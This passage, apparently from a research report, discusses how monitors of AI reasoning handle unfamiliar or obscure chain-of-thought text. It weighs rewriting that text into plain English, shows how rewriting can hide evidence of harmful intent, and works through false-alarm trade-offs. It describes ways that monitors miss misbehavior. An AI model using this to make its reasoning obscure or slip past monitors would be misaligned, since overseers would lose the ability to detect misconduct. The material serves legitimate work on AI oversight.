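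The method is better suited to missing information than to unfamiliar style. Anwar and colleagues distinguish three problems: reasoning that omits what a monitor needs, reasoning that is hard to understand, and mistakes by the monitor. They target only the first. The reward uses the model's own probabilities, so a chain of thought in strange vocabulary could earn a high reward if the model found it informative. The penalty discourages new private meanings but doesn't require ordinary English.

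### Rewriting text into plain style

An operator could have a language model rewrite odd text in plain English before a monitor judges it. This might help whether the monitor reacts to rare wording or slang, or can't follow the text. An activation probe wouldn't benefit in the same way, because it uses the watched model's activations. If that model read the rewritten text, it would produce new activations, which may not carry the same signs of misbehavior as the ones it produced while writing the original.

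Rewriting can also remove evidence. In Karne's experiments, Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of blunt harmful requests but only 15% of indirect ones. A rewriter could therefore cause a miss by making a blunt statement more tactful, even if it kept the meaning, or a false alarm by stating a vague aim too confidently. Results from the word-count classifiers tested by Ivanova and colleagues suggest that apologies, hesitations and unusual words can also help predict what a model will do.

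Keeping the original avoids some of this loss. OpenAI suggests a similar arrangement in which a separate model summarizes the reasoning for users and the original stays available for monitoring. A monitor could judge both versions and raise an alarm if either looked suspicious, but this would add false alarms. Karne found that combining two different monitors in this way never beat the best single monitor when the pair and the single monitor were held to the same 1% limit on false alarms. He didn't test a single monitor on two versions of a text.

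Rewriting only the text that the monitor has flagged would take less computation. In the earlier example with 100,000 sessions, the monitor flagged 504 sessions in the unfamiliar style, of which 500 were harmless. If rewriting cut the false-alarm rate for that style from 10% to 1%, about 50 of the 500 false alarms would remain. The rewriter would process only about 0.5% of all sessions. However, it couldn't catch misconduct that the monitor had missed, and it might clear some of the four true alarms.
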